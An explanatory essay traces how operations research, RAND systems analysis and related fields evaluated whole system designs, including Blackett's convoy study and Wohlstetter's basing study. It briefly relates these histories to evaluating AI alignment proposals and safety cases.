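# How research communities that evaluate whole system designs have been organised and funded, and what this implies for AI alignment proposals

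## What does it mean to evaluate a whole design?

Evaluating a whole design means judging whether a complete system would meet its purpose, at what cost and under which assumptions. The system may be an air defence network, a spacecraft, a climate policy or a plan for deploying an AI system safely. Evaluators combine what specialists in several fields already know about the parts to answer a question that none of those fields answers alone. This kind of research, called synthesis, rarely produces new theories or better parts.

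Most research is narrower, and for good reason. Charles Hitch was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), he defended broad studies but conceded that almost all scientific and technological progress had come from "scientists wearing blinders". He argued that a scientist developing materials for rocket engines lowers his chances of success by pondering whether big wars are more likely than small ones. Breadth also reduces detail, because whatever an analyst adds to a study displaces something else. Hitch therefore wanted analysts to "factor" a problem by keeping the variables that matter most to the decision and suppressing or lumping together the rest. He had no rule for doing this well, and he thought that most failed analyses went wrong at this step, either by including too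 much or by leaving out a critical factor.

### The fields that do this work

Operations research (OR), which the British call operational research, is the scientific study of how an organisation's operations and equipment perform, done to inform decisions. Miser (1980), in *Operations Research and Systems Analysis*, traces the name to Britain in 1938, when a disappointing air exercise showed that the country had radar and a modern fighter but had not yet made an effective system of the two. OR analysts use records of real operations to produce measures of performance and advice on using existing equipment better. They write for commanders and, since the war, executives. The US National Research Council's *Operations Research with special reference to nonmilitary research* (1951) distinguished OR from most applied science, which aims at new or improved equipment, materials and processes.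 One of its examples is a brief wartime study which predicted that changing the depth at which depth bombs exploded would make aircraft five times as effective against submarines, as it did once the forces made the change.

Systems analysis, which RAND developed after 1945, compares alternative future systems by cost, effectiveness and risk. Hitch listed its elements as an objective, two or more systems that might achieve it, the cost of each, a mathematical model connecting all of these, and a criterion for choosing. He gave the same list for OR. The two differ in how much the analyst can take as fixed. In choosing a wartime bomber formation, the analyst already knew the aircraft, the bombs, the targets and the enemy's defences, and had at most sixteen cases to compare. For a bomber that will fly in ten years, none of those four things is fixed. Ten variables with two possible values each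 make 1,024 cases, and with four values each they make more than a million. Systems analysis produces a ranking of systems, or advice of the form "if you want this, choose X; if that, choose Y". Its main users were officers deciding what to develop and buy, as in RAND's studies of bombers and their bases.

Systems engineering is the discipline of specifying, integrating and checking a complex system as a whole across its life. Its practitioners turn the needs and constraints of everyone with a stake in the system into a solution and support that solution throughout its life, according to the international standard reproduced in NIST's *systems engineering* glossary entry. They produce requirements, an architecture and tests, which customers and project managers use. INCOSE's *Systems Engineering*, a statement by the field's professional society, gives the goal as managing risk, including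 the risks of late delivery, excess cost and a product the customer does not want. It proposes measuring the usefulness of the work by how far it reduces such risks. SEBoK's *Systems Engineering Overview*, part of the field's online handbook, places construction, manufacturing, funding and general management outside the discipline.

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) are computer models that combine energy, the economy, land and climate to compare climate policies. The modellers' association, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), divides them into two classes. Cost-benefit models use a few highly aggregated equations to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Economists use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary harm from one more tonne of emissions. Process-based models represent power plants, transport, farming and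 forests in much more detail, but most of them leave out the effect of climate damage on the economy. Modellers enter assumptions about economic growth, technology and policy, and the models project energy use, land use, emissions and costs, often to the end of the century, for governments, companies and civil society.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a plan for training, checking and deploying an AI system to achieve this. The parts of such a plan interact, so a good result for one part may not carry over to the whole. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that two products built on the same AI model can differ in how well aligned they are. It proposes to test this by changing only the software around the model. One version would answer at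 once, another would first ask the user to clarify, and another would present a plan and wait for confirmation. If tests of the model alone were enough, all the versions should perform about equally well. Some developers already write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a whole system is acceptably safe in a particular use.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose between two air defences. Defence A has the better radar, which detects 90% of raiders, but its fighters stop only 30% of those. Defence B detects 60% of raiders and stops 60% of those. The share of all raiders stopped is the product of the two rates, so A stops 27% and B stops 36%.

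A radar engineer who looked only at detection would choose A and might spend the next budget on better radar. But even perfect detection would raise A only to 30%, still below B, while adding ten points to the fighters' rate would raise A to 36%. Perfecting a part at the expense of the whole is usually called suboptimisation.

Roland McKean, a colleague of Hitch's at RAND, used "suboptimisation" more neutrally in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), to mean any choice made below the top level of an organisation. McKean thought no large organisation could do without such choices. They do harm when the lower level uses a test that conflicts with the aim of the whole. A sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense, or a foreman who minimises rejects, can do better on that test while the firm loses profit. Costs and gains to other departments are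 especially easy to miss.

Sometimes one part of a system has to perform below its best so that the whole can meet its requirements. Miser describes how two analysts in Gainesville, Florida, assigned pupils to schools under a court's desegregation order. They required every school to have between 25% and 35% Black pupils, then minimised the distance pupils travelled. Compared with the best plan that ignored race, theirs needed 20% more bus miles for elementary schools, 6% more for middle schools and 7% more for high schools. Their plan was worse on bus miles alone, but the buses served a school system that had to comply with the order.

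The choice between A and B also depends on the criterion, the rule or test by which an evaluator prefers one design to another. McKean stressed that a criterion is nearly always a stand-in for what the evaluator cares about. A firm that cannot find out how each option would affect its profits over many years settles for something like the cost of delivering parts within 48 hours. "Share of raiders stopped" is a stand-in too. It suits a long war of attrition, in which an attacker who loses a third of his aircraft on every raid soon has few left, but not a nuclear attack, in which one bomber that gets through can destroy a city. If three bombers come and their fates are independent, B stops all three about 5% of the time and A about 2%. B still ranks first, but the government needs to know that neither defence is good enough.

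Taking cost into account can also mislead. If B costs twice as much as A, then A stops more raiders per pound, and choosing by that ratio would favour A however many raiders got through. McKean preferred subtracting costs from gains to using any ratio, but this requires measuring both in the same unit, and Hitch pointed out that military analysts seldom have one.

Hitch reported a case from a RAND study of air defence. The Air Defense Command estimated that certain interceptors had a 50% chance of killing a bomber they intercepted, and most experienced officers were content with this because nothing in the Second World War had come close to it. The RAND analysts started from the attack the country now expected, which was one or a very few massive atomic strikes. They also counted the full cost of getting an interceptor into position to fire, which was so high that even lavish spending on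 armament hardly changed the total. More armament would raise the defence's killing power by nearly half, while the extra weight would reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5%. Hitch was sure that some officers had already worked this out in their heads, but the doctrine changed only after the analysts presented their study.

Analysts themselves have chosen bad criteria. Majone (1981), in *The Genesis of Applied Systems Analysis*, retells Hitch's example of wartime convoys, which analysts judged by the ratio of enemy losses to their own side's losses. Larger convoys improved the ratio, but they also congested the ports, slowed the ships and lengthened the turnaround between voyages, all of which mattered for winning the war. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that his colleagues usually chose a criterion by "assuming the first plausible payoff function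 which springs to mind".

It is unclear who should choose instead. A client can describe general aims, but McKean thought the researcher usually had to turn them into a usable test, since nobody would hand him one "on a platter". Hitch went further in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960) and wanted analysts to help clarify the objectives themselves. An analyst who does this has some influence over what the client wants, and can no longer claim to supply only the facts.

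The figures so far apply to clear skies and a passive enemy. If the enemy jams the radar and both detection rates fall by 30 percentage points, A detects 60% of raiders and B detects 30%, and each stops 18%. Recalculating a result under changed assumptions is called sensitivity analysis.

| Effect of jamming on detection | A stops | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 36% |
| Falls by 20 points | 21% | 24% |
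| Falls by 30 points | 18% | 18% |
| Falls by 40 points | 15% | 12% |
| Falls by half | 13.5% | 18% |

The break-even value is 30 points. B is better if jamming removes fewer points than that, and A is better if it removes more. The last row assumes instead that jamming removes a fixed proportion of detections, in which case B stays ahead unless jamming removes every detection. The evaluator therefore does not need an exact forecast of the enemy's jammers. Radar specialists need only say which kind of loss to expect and, if it is a loss in points, whether it will exceed 30. Hitch valued the method because it directs "the intuition of experts" to a question they can manage. Majone quotes two other RAND analysts who thought that skill with break-even calculations, more than almost anything else, separated professionals from amateurs.

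The alternative is to put a best guess in every slot and calculate once. Hitch showed how badly this can fail. If a study depends on ten uncertain factors and each best guess has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6%. Climate modellers face the same difficulty when they project over a century. *Annex III* (Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues, 2022), part of a report by the UN's climate panel, describes how modellers vary the date and price at which carbon capture becomes available, then compare the costs of reaching a climate target. A large difference in cost indicates that the technology is worth developing early.

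Sensitivity analysis can also prompt the evaluator to revise the design. A's radar with B's fighters would stop 54% of raiders. If jamming cut detection by 30 percentage points, the combination would still stop 36%, as many as B stops without jamming. The example doesn't show whether the two would work together or what the combination would cost. Hitch thought that prompting people to invent better systems was arguably the most valuable thing systems analysis did.

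### What to ask of a community of evaluators

The arithmetic above is easy, but estimating the inputs is hard because they come from radar engineering, fighter tactics, intelligence about the enemy and budgeting, and Hitch observed that nobody is expert in more than one or two such fields. He saw systems analysis as a framework for combining the judgement of many experts, but admitted that, judged by its results, the case for it on broad problems was "comparatively unproved".

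If nobody is expert in the whole, it is also hard to say who can check the work. Majone argues that in a discipline like physics, colleagues who share standards weed out weak ideas. Systems analysts must satisfy such colleagues and also be useful to an organisation that acts on their advice, and a study can do either without the other. Miser notes that many reports of major systems analyses never reach the scientific literature because they are too long for a journal article and closely tied to policy decisions.

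For each community, then, it matters who paid for the work, since the sponsor can influence which designs are evaluated and how long the analysts have. It also matters who used the results, because the user may not be the sponsor, and an evaluator without a user may never see how a design performs in practice. The evaluators' publication venues determined who could find their mistakes, and the kinds of work that earned credit determined whether an able researcher could make a career of evaluating other people's designs.

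## How did the first operational research groups gain access and money?

Operational research grew out of Britain's work on radar, and at first the radar budget paid for it. Late in 1934 the Air Ministry, which ran the Royal Air Force (RAF), asked a committee of scientists whether recent science could improve defence against bombers. Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College in London, chaired the committee. Within months the ministry was supporting Robert Watson-Watt's experiments in detecting aircraft by radio. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the Treasury allowed £12,300 for the first year. By the end of July 1935 Watson-Watt's team could detect a known aircraft 39 miles away.

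Radar was of little use unless fighters could reach the bombers it detected. In 1936, at Tizard's urging, a few RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, began trials at Biggin Hill to find out how radar could guide fighters to an approaching raid. The trials lasted about two years, and all of Fighter Command adopted the resulting technique. Around the time of the disappointing air exercise of 1938, A. P. Rowe of the radar research station at Bawdsey set up two more teams. One studied how staff combined the reports of several radar stations, which often disagreed, into a single track for each raid, and the other watched controllers directing fighters. The first team found, among other things, that RAF operators with six months' daily practice read the radar better than the scientists did.

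In the summer of 1939 Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked for a section of these scientists to stay permanently at his headquarters. The Air Ministry history gives three reasons for this unusual step. Hardly anyone outside Bawdsey understood radar. The RAF's own technical officers were more interested in the equipment than in the wider effects of using it. And the designers at Bawdsey wanted to know how their equipment performed in action. Dowding already depended on what these civilians knew, so nobody had to persuade him of the value of a new science. The radar programme already paid most of them, so they needed no separate budget.

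### The terms of the arrangement

The Air Ministry later took nominal control of the section, but Dowding's successor, Sir Sholto Douglas, insisted that the section answer to him for its work. Coastal Command and Bomber Command followed this precedent. The ministry sponsored the work and the commander used it. The analysts worked in the same building as the people who could act on their advice. At Bomber Command, the head of the section could see the commander-in-chief at any time. His staff had access to all information about past operations, and they reconstructed each raid from crews' reports and from photographs taken as the bombs fell.

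A section this close to its command might not report that the command was failing. Bomber Command's worst news came from outside the command. In 1941 Lord Cherwell, the Prime Minister's scientific adviser, prompted a study of photographs from that summer's night raids. The Prime Minister's Statistical Section concluded that only about a quarter of the bombers whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. Bomber Command did not set up its own section until that September, after the study, so the episode does not show whether an internal group would have been as blunt.

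By 1943 Fighter Command had 63 scientific staff. The early members included engineers, physicists, botanists, a statistician, an insurance executive, graduates in English and geography, and a mineralogist who became an expert on aligning aircraft guns. By March 1945 the RAF's commands at home and overseas employed 200 scientific officers in operational research. Many had no academic reputation. The work required a practical outlook and a talent for getting other people to cooperate. Their reports went to staff officers, and they had no duty to publish. Because they were useful, commanders kept asking them for small pieces of advice, and routine work risked leaving too little time for original studies.

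The United States copied the arrangement in 1942. Captain Wilder Baker, who ran a new anti-submarine unit in Boston, had met British analysts and asked Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to organise a similar group. Merrill, a retired engineer from a US Navy laboratory, writes that the group grew from seven scientists in May 1942 to 80 at the end of the war, when its budget was $800,000 a year, or $10,000 per scientist. Morse's analysts pressed for permission to observe operations themselves and for access to senior officers. They got both, and commonly spent six months at a time in the field.

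That October, two lawyers and four scientists joined the US Eighth Air Force in Britain, and Bomber Command's section trained them. The statistician William Youden, one of the Eighth Air Force's analysts, proposed that all the bombers in a formation release their bombs when the leader did. Regulations forbade this, but nobody knew why. *History of Operations Research* (Gass and Assad, 2011) repeats a claim that the change put at least eleven times as many bombs on target.

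Like most early operational research, Youden's proposal needed no elaborate mathematics. The historian William Thomas, in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), finds that the wartime groups mostly gathered and sifted evidence to decide whether tactics needed rethinking, and that "little of it involved mathematical modeling". Patrick Blackett, the physicist who led operational research at Coastal Command and then the Admiralty, took the same view of his own work. As Gass and Assad quote him, the wise analyst looks for results "so obvious as not to need elaborate statistical methods". INFORMS, the professional society, instead describes the early methods as "mainly mathematical" in its *Time Line for Operations Research, On the Occasion of OR's 50th Anniversary* (2002). Morse's group leaned further towards theory than Blackett's. Half of its first members were mathematicians, and it developed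 a mathematical theory of how to search for submarines. According to Thomas, all the other mathematical methods that operations research later adopted began in other fields.

### How large should a convoy be?

In the autumn of 1942, German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic at a crippling rate. Blackett's group at the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, looked for a way to reduce the losses without waiting for more aircraft. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes the study and quotes Blackett at length.

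The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It preferred about 40 ships and forbade more than 60. Its rule of thumb was to give a convoy of N merchant ships 3 + N/10 escorts, so a convoy of 20 had five and a convoy of 60 had nine. Nobody seemed to know where the rule came from. Blackett noticed that it did not fit the preference for small convoys. If the rule made convoys of every size equally safe, then three convoys of 20, with 15 escorts between them, were no safer than one convoy of 60 with nine. If the 60 ships sailed together with all 15 escorts, they ought to be safer than in three separate convoys.

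Records from the previous two years supported him. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them. Larger convoys averaged 54 ships and lost 1.1%. The larger convoys therefore also lost fewer ships per convoy, about 0.6 compared with 0.8.

Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, and his group spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly in what captured U-boat crews had told their interrogators. They divided the risk into three steps:

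ships lost per convoy = chance that a U-boat sights the convoy × chance that it gets past the escorts × ships it sinks once inside

U-boats were nearly as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. Their chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, a U-boat sank the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because even a small convoy had more ships than one U-boat could attack. So with equally dense escorts, every convoy could expect to lose the same number of ships, and the percentage lost would fall as the convoy grew.

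Large convoys also made it easier to space escorts closely, because merchant ships fill an area while escorts guard only its edge. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) compares four small convoys with one that combines all their ships and escorts. The combined convoy covers four times the area of a small one but has only twice the perimeter. Suppose each small convoy has five escorts around a perimeter of ten miles, or one every two miles. The combined convoy then has 20 escorts around 20 miles, or one every mile. If doubling the density halves a U-boat's chance of getting through, each attack is half as dangerous. The U-boats also have one convoy to find instead of four. According to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League, another analyst supplied this geometry only after Blackett had reached his conclusion from the statistics. Blackett had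 tested the conclusion by imagining his own children making the crossing.

The Admiralty changed its orders in the spring of 1943 after weeks of argument, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic.

*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of the post-war report by Morse's group, gives a similar result from a study of 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

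| Merchant ships in convoy | Average ships sunk per convoy | Average escorts per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 30–49 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 50–69 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

A ship in the largest convoys ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest. The analysts conceded that there were too few losses for statistical certainty. Their figures also don't make clear how escorts affected losses. Convoys of every size had six or seven escorts, so the large convoys had thinner screens, which should have let more U-boats through. Other records suggested that escorts mattered. U-boats attacking in packs sank an average of 0.88 ships each when a convoy had one to four escorts, and 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen.

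The same analysts counted the port delays that convoy analysts had overlooked in Hitch's example. They imagined a ship that spends 10 days at sea, then 15 days in port if convoys have 30 ships or 20 days if convoys have 90. The larger convoys lengthen each round from 25 days to 30, so the fleet carries about 17% less cargo (the analysts put it at 20%). They thought larger convoys were worthwhile only if they saved a comparable share of the ships.

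Blackett's result, that large convoys were the better design, held against the tactics the Germans used but not against every tactic open to them. U-boat captains usually slipped inside a convoy and picked out individual ships. If several had instead fired salvos into the whole convoy from outside the escorts, a convoy four times as large would have looked twice as dense from the side, and each torpedo would have been twice as likely to hit a ship. Admiralty analysts had described this kind of attack as early as September 1940. Lloyd and colleagues simulated it against convoy SC107, which lost 15 ships to a pack of 14 U-boats in 1942. In the simulation, 16 U-boats sank 29 ships, or 1.8 per U-boat, compared with 1.1 in the actual attack. The Germans never adopted the tactic, which Lloyd and colleagues attribute partly to their lack of comparable operational research.

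### Who paid after 1945

When the war ended, Morse's scientists began returning to their universities. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Navy, wanted to keep some of them. He also wanted their findings to stay independent, which he thought required an academic home. On 1 November 1945 the Navy signed a contract with MIT to run the group, which now had a staff of 25. According to Merrill, the group grew from 40 to 60 during the Korean War and again sent analysts into the field.

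The US Army had its own Operations Research Office. The Air Force supported RAND and also Project SCOOP, a Pentagon programme begun in 1947 to plan the Air Force's requirements by computer. SCOOP's chief mathematician, George Dantzig, developed linear programming, a method of finding the best use of limited resources when all the relationships in a problem are proportional. According to Gass and Assad, the project also paid for research at other institutions, including Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Morse used two small grants from Navy and Army research offices to support graduate students at MIT. The military was now paying for mathematics that university researchers could publish, as well as for advice to commanders.

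American universities also had civilian funding. In 1949 William Larimer Mellon, the president of Gulf Oil, gave Carnegie six million dollars for a school of industrial administration, which became an early centre for applying operations research to industry. Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland sold week-long courses to managers and assigned graduate students to sponsored projects. Its operations research faculty grew from six in 1951 to thirty in 1957.

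Civilian operational research grew more slowly in Britain than in the United States, at least in universities. Former wartime analysts took the method into British government and private companies, and the field's first journal, *Operational Research Quarterly*, started there in 1950. But Case Institute of Technology, in Ohio, was the first to offer both master's and doctoral degrees in the subject.

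### A profession for every executive

On 26 May 1952, 73 people from universities, companies and the armed forces met at an estate in Harriman, New York, and founded the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), with Morse as its first president. OR/MS Today's *History Lesson* (2017) reports that the society started a journal within the year and that 400 people came to its first national meeting. Almost everyone at the early meetings worked for industry, government or the military.

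Some ORSA members soon complained that Morse's circle cared too much about mathematics and wartime problems and too little about management. In December 1953 a group of them founded a rival, The Institute of Management Sciences. The group also disagreed among themselves. C. West Churchman, a philosopher, objected that Dantzig's linear programming found the best plan only in terms of monetary costs and benefits as management counted them, and left out ethics. By the end of the decade ORSA had about 3,000 members and the institute more than 2,600, and many people belonged to both.

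The founders wanted more than a society of specialists. Thomas describes a common belief that operations research would become a "super-profession" and absorb time-and-motion study, cost accounting and market research. In 1951 Ellis Johnson, the head of the Army's group, suggested setting up a White House team immediately to work on "national political objectives".

Thomas thinks the hope failed because its supporters underestimated the competition. Executives already had accountants, consultants and experienced managers, and a newcomer who offered only "scientific method" struggled to show what he added. The mathematical techniques had a narrower use, but they were plainly new. Many wartime veterans regretted the turn towards theory, but Thomas argues that the profession might not have kept its vitality without these techniques.

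His explanation fits the wartime history. Dowding took in civilians because they understood radar and his own officers did not, while few company directors after the war had a similar gap in their staff's expertise. It also fits what happened later, when many companies broke up their operations research groups and moved the analysts into finance and other departments. The analysts kept using the same methods but came to think of themselves as finance people.

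## What did broad, long-term funding buy at RAND?

Wartime operational research groups mostly worked on their commanders' problems. At RAND, the US Air Force paid for a continuing programme and let the researchers choose many of the problems. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during the war, wanted scientists to go on planning for air power in peacetime. In October 1945 he worked out the project with Edward Bowles, an MIT researcher who advised the Air Forces, and three men from Douglas Aircraft, a Californian manufacturer. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the project's start to that December, under a contract with Douglas.

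RAND's contract called for "a continuing program of scientific study and research" to give the Air Force "independent objective analyses" (quoted in Hounshell, 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*). Under the founders' terms, as described in *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), RAND's anniversary history by its own staff, the project would cover nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, especially over the long term. The terms also said that researchers would have access to decision-makers without having to defend the service's doctrine, and that RAND would decide what to study as far as possible.

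The Air Force could still ask for urgent studies. In 1946 Major General Curtis LeMay wanted a study of satellites within three weeks because the Navy had commissioned its own. RAND's first report, 324 pages long and completed eleven years before Sputnik, concluded that existing technology could put a satellite into orbit.

Within two years the project had more than 200 professional staff. Managers at Douglas by then saw it as a handicap, because the Air Force could not comfortably buy aircraft from a company whose employees advised it on what to buy. The researchers disliked working in a firm organised around products. RAND became an independent non-profit corporation on 14 May 1948 and took over the contract on 1 November.

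The Ford Foundation gave RAND an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan. The sum is uncertain because Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* puts the foundation's loan alone at $1 million, while another Philanthropy Roundtable page gives $1 million as the total from both loans. In 1952 the foundation enlarged its loan so that RAND could diversify. RAND also put up its own building in Santa Monica. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, its small offices surrounded courtyards, and an economist could not walk far without meeting a physicist or an engineer.

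Most of the research budget still went to engineering. In the first half of 1949, the missiles, electronics and aircraft departments received 62% of it, and social science and economics together received 17%.

The researchers' freedom also had limits inside RAND. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, recalls in the anniversary history that anyone with a radical idea had to face sceptical specialists, then managers nervous about the client, and only then the Air Force. RAND could be stubborn with the Air Force. In 1962 the Secretary of the Air Force, under pressure from Congress to spend less on consultants, tried to rein RAND in. RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it immediately. The Secretary's deputy reported that he had given way "with a gun at our head". The Air Force depended heavily on RAND by then, which probably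 protected the researchers more than the wording of the contract did.

### Paxson's search for the best bomber

RAND's first large systems analysis was its most ambitious. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician, wanted to find the best way for the United States to bomb the Soviet Union. His team calculated results for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, looking for the most damage at the least cost. They assumed the campaign would be a single strike. They finished soon after the United States discovered in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and the report came out in 1950.

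Paxson recommended a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers, much like those of the Second World War, to carry atomic bombs, along with decoys to confuse the defenders. Hounshell quotes the writer Fred Kaplan, who says that Air Force officers, almost all of them pilots, "hated the study". They had hoped RAND would recommend a bomber that far outperformed existing aircraft.

There were better reasons to reject Paxson's study than the pilots' taste in aircraft. His team had ignored how little fissile material the country had for making bombs, which could reverse the study's conclusion. Suppose the same budget buys either 150 cheap bombers, half of which reach their targets, or 50 expensive ones, 80% of which do. If every bomber carries an atomic bomb, the cheap fleet delivers 75 bombs and the expensive fleet 40. If the country has only 50 bombs, the cheap fleet delivers 25 and the expensive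 fleet still delivers 40. Sending the empty bombers as decoys might narrow the gap, but damage per dollar is no longer an adequate test when bombs are scarce. The study also assumed a single strike, which favoured cheap bombers by ignoring the value of aircraft that return and can fly again.

RAND's researchers called this the specification problem. They had to decide what to maximise, and whether anyone could find a maximum for something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. The problem recurred in their next big study, on the air defence of the United States. Edward Barlow, a radar designer, divided the subject among teams working on fighters, radar, guns, tactics and more than a dozen other specialities. RAND's anniversary history credits the study with ideas that foreshadowed later weapons, including the Army's Hawk missile system, while Hounshell judges it a failure because it did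 not produce a workable plan for the whole of air warfare. After finishing the study in 1951, RAND decided to stop attempting broad analyses in that field and instead pick out "key component problems in which large payoffs may exist".

### Wohlstetter's bases

One such problem arose in 1951, when the Air Force asked for help choosing sites for new overseas bases. Its jet bombers could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States without refuelling. According to the anniversary history, Air Force planners expected a layout that would make an American first strike as effective as possible. Albert Wohlstetter and a small team instead asked what would happen if the Soviet Union attacked the bases.

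RAND's report R-266, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), treated the bomber force as fixed. The Air Force expected to have about 1,600 B-47s, including the reconnaissance version, by 1956. A B-47 could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, but bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. The Air Force had planned to keep most of the bombers on 30 bases at home and move them to about 70 bases overseas when war began.

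A base's location fixes its distance from the targets, from weak points in the enemy's defences, from American supplies and from the enemy's own bombers. Moving closer to the targets saves fuel and tankers but makes the base easier to attack. The team compared four ways of making this trade:

| Where the bombers operate in wartime | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Overseas bases close to the Soviet Union | Moderate cost if the enemy uses few bombs against them, high cost if it uses many |
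| Overseas bases further back | The worst of the four: still exposed, and expensive to reach targets from |
| US bases, with refuelling in the air | Less exposed, but needs very large numbers of tankers |
| US bases, with refuelling on the ground overseas | The cheapest, and little affected by a heavier attack |

The cost of air refuelling rose steeply with distance. With tankers, a B-47 force cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200. Adding an overseas refuelling base raised the cost of buying a wing of bombers and operating it for three years by only about 15%. Keeping a wing overseas all the time added more than 50% to its peacetime cost. The team calculated that destroying 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets in a summer campaign would cost 3.2 times as much with the system that refuelled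 in the air as with the one that refuelled on the ground.

The vulnerability results were worse than the cost results. A single mass Soviet attack with 120 atomic bombs on the medium bombers' home bases could put 75% to 85% of the bombers out of action. With enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the losses would fall below 20%. Most overseas bases would not get that warning, and five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea. However, a bomber that only refuelled overseas would spend only two or three hours on a base near enemy territory. If the Air Force varied the times and used many bases, an attacker would probably find any given base empty.

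Bases further back did badly in the comparison, although they look like a sensible compromise between safety and range. The extra distance raised the cost of every mission but gave little protection, because the enemy could wreck the parked aircraft with one atomic bomb and had no need to come back.

The team did more than Paxson's had to test whether its ranking depended on its assumptions. It calculated costs for attacks on the bases with 30 bombs and with 120. It also reversed the criterion, giving each system the same budget and counting the targets destroyed, and ground refuelling then led by even more. Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that some cases favoured overseas operating bases, such as attacks on rapidly changing targets. Most of their campaigns, however, used only one set of targets.

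RAND's long-term funding gave the small core team support that a narrow contract for choosing bases might not have provided. The team drew on specialists throughout the organisation and reused parts of earlier studies, including the two reports from the air defence work. Another RAND team had independently confirmed the findings about bombers on American bases. James Digby, who advised Wohlstetter informally, later wrote in the anniversary history that RAND's influence owed much to the many technical studies behind its recommendations.

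### How much did the basing study change?

Wohlstetter's team took its findings to the Air Force and, according to RAND's anniversary history, "aggressively pressed their case" against strong opposition. INFORMS credits the study with helping to shift American strategy towards deterrence by a force that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, known as a secure second strike. Hounshell thinks the study probably had more effect on Air Force policy than any other RAND systems study before 1962. But he complains that its fame has distorted RAND's history, and compares writers who rely on it to people describing an elephant from its tail.

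The report gives some reason to doubt that outsiders corrected a stubborn Air Force. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that by April 1954 the Air Force was already moving towards the system they preferred. Some medium-bomber wings were to use overseas bases only for refuelling, heavy bombers already operated in a similar way, and the Air Force had a plan for evacuating its home bases. The study had been under way since 1951, so its early findings may have led to some of these changes, but the timing alone doesn't show whether they did.

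*Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, Vick and Ashby's RAND history of research on air bases, describes parallel work within the government. A joint air defence board began studying aircraft shelters in 1952, and another committee recommended strengthening base facilities in 1954. The Air Force did not simply adopt the report by Wohlstetter's team. To protect its bombers, it eventually chose early warning, fighters, dispersal, and keeping some bombers on alert. The team had recommended better warning and faster evacuation, but had found that operating bombers in many small, scattered units tended to cost more than it saved.

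Even RAND's own accounts of R-266 disagree. Builder recalls a proposal to rely more on tanker aircraft, although R-266 called for slightly fewer tankers than the Air Force planned. Digby writes that the Air Force resisted the recommendations at first and heeded them in 1960, when Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the report, argued for putting Atlas missiles in underground silos. The silo episode is the better case for lasting influence, because Rowen was applying the report's idea that a deterrent has to survive the first attack to missiles, which had nothing to do with refuelling bases.

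### Theory as a by-product

Wartime methods suited systems that changed little during the analysis. But a bombing campaign changes daily, because each day's losses limit what the commander can do the next day. Hounshell traces much of RAND's mathematics to the difficulty of analysing such changing systems. INFORMS names Paxson's study as one reason Richard Bellman, a RAND mathematician, developed dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of decisions.

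Bellman's method starts from the end. An analyst works out the best final decision for every situation that could arise, then uses those answers to choose the decision before it, and so on back to the present. In symbols, if *s* is the current situation and *n* decisions remain,

V(n, s) = the largest value, over all possible decisions, of [immediate gain + V(n − 1, next situation)].

V is the best total the planner can still achieve. Ten decisions with four options each make more than a million possible plans. If only four situations can arise at each stage, working backwards takes at most 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 calculations. The saving shrinks as the number of possible situations grows, so planners still need to simplify the problem.

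RAND published its first report on dynamic programming in 1953. Existing computers also couldn't handle Paxson's calculations, which encouraged RAND to build its own computer, the JOHNNIAC. George Dantzig moved from the Pentagon to RAND in 1952, and for the next decade RAND was the world's centre for linear programming.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem was less closely connected to evaluation. Arrow, an economist, was visiting RAND in the late 1940s when Olaf Helmer, a mathematician there, asked how game theory could treat a nation as a single player with consistent preferences. Arrow found that this was not possible in general.

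Suppose three officials are choosing between bombers, missiles and submarines. The first ranks them in that order. The second ranks missiles first, then submarines, then bombers. The third ranks submarines first, then bombers, then missiles. A majority prefers bombers to missiles, missiles to submarines, and submarines to bombers, so the group has no consistent first choice, although each official does.

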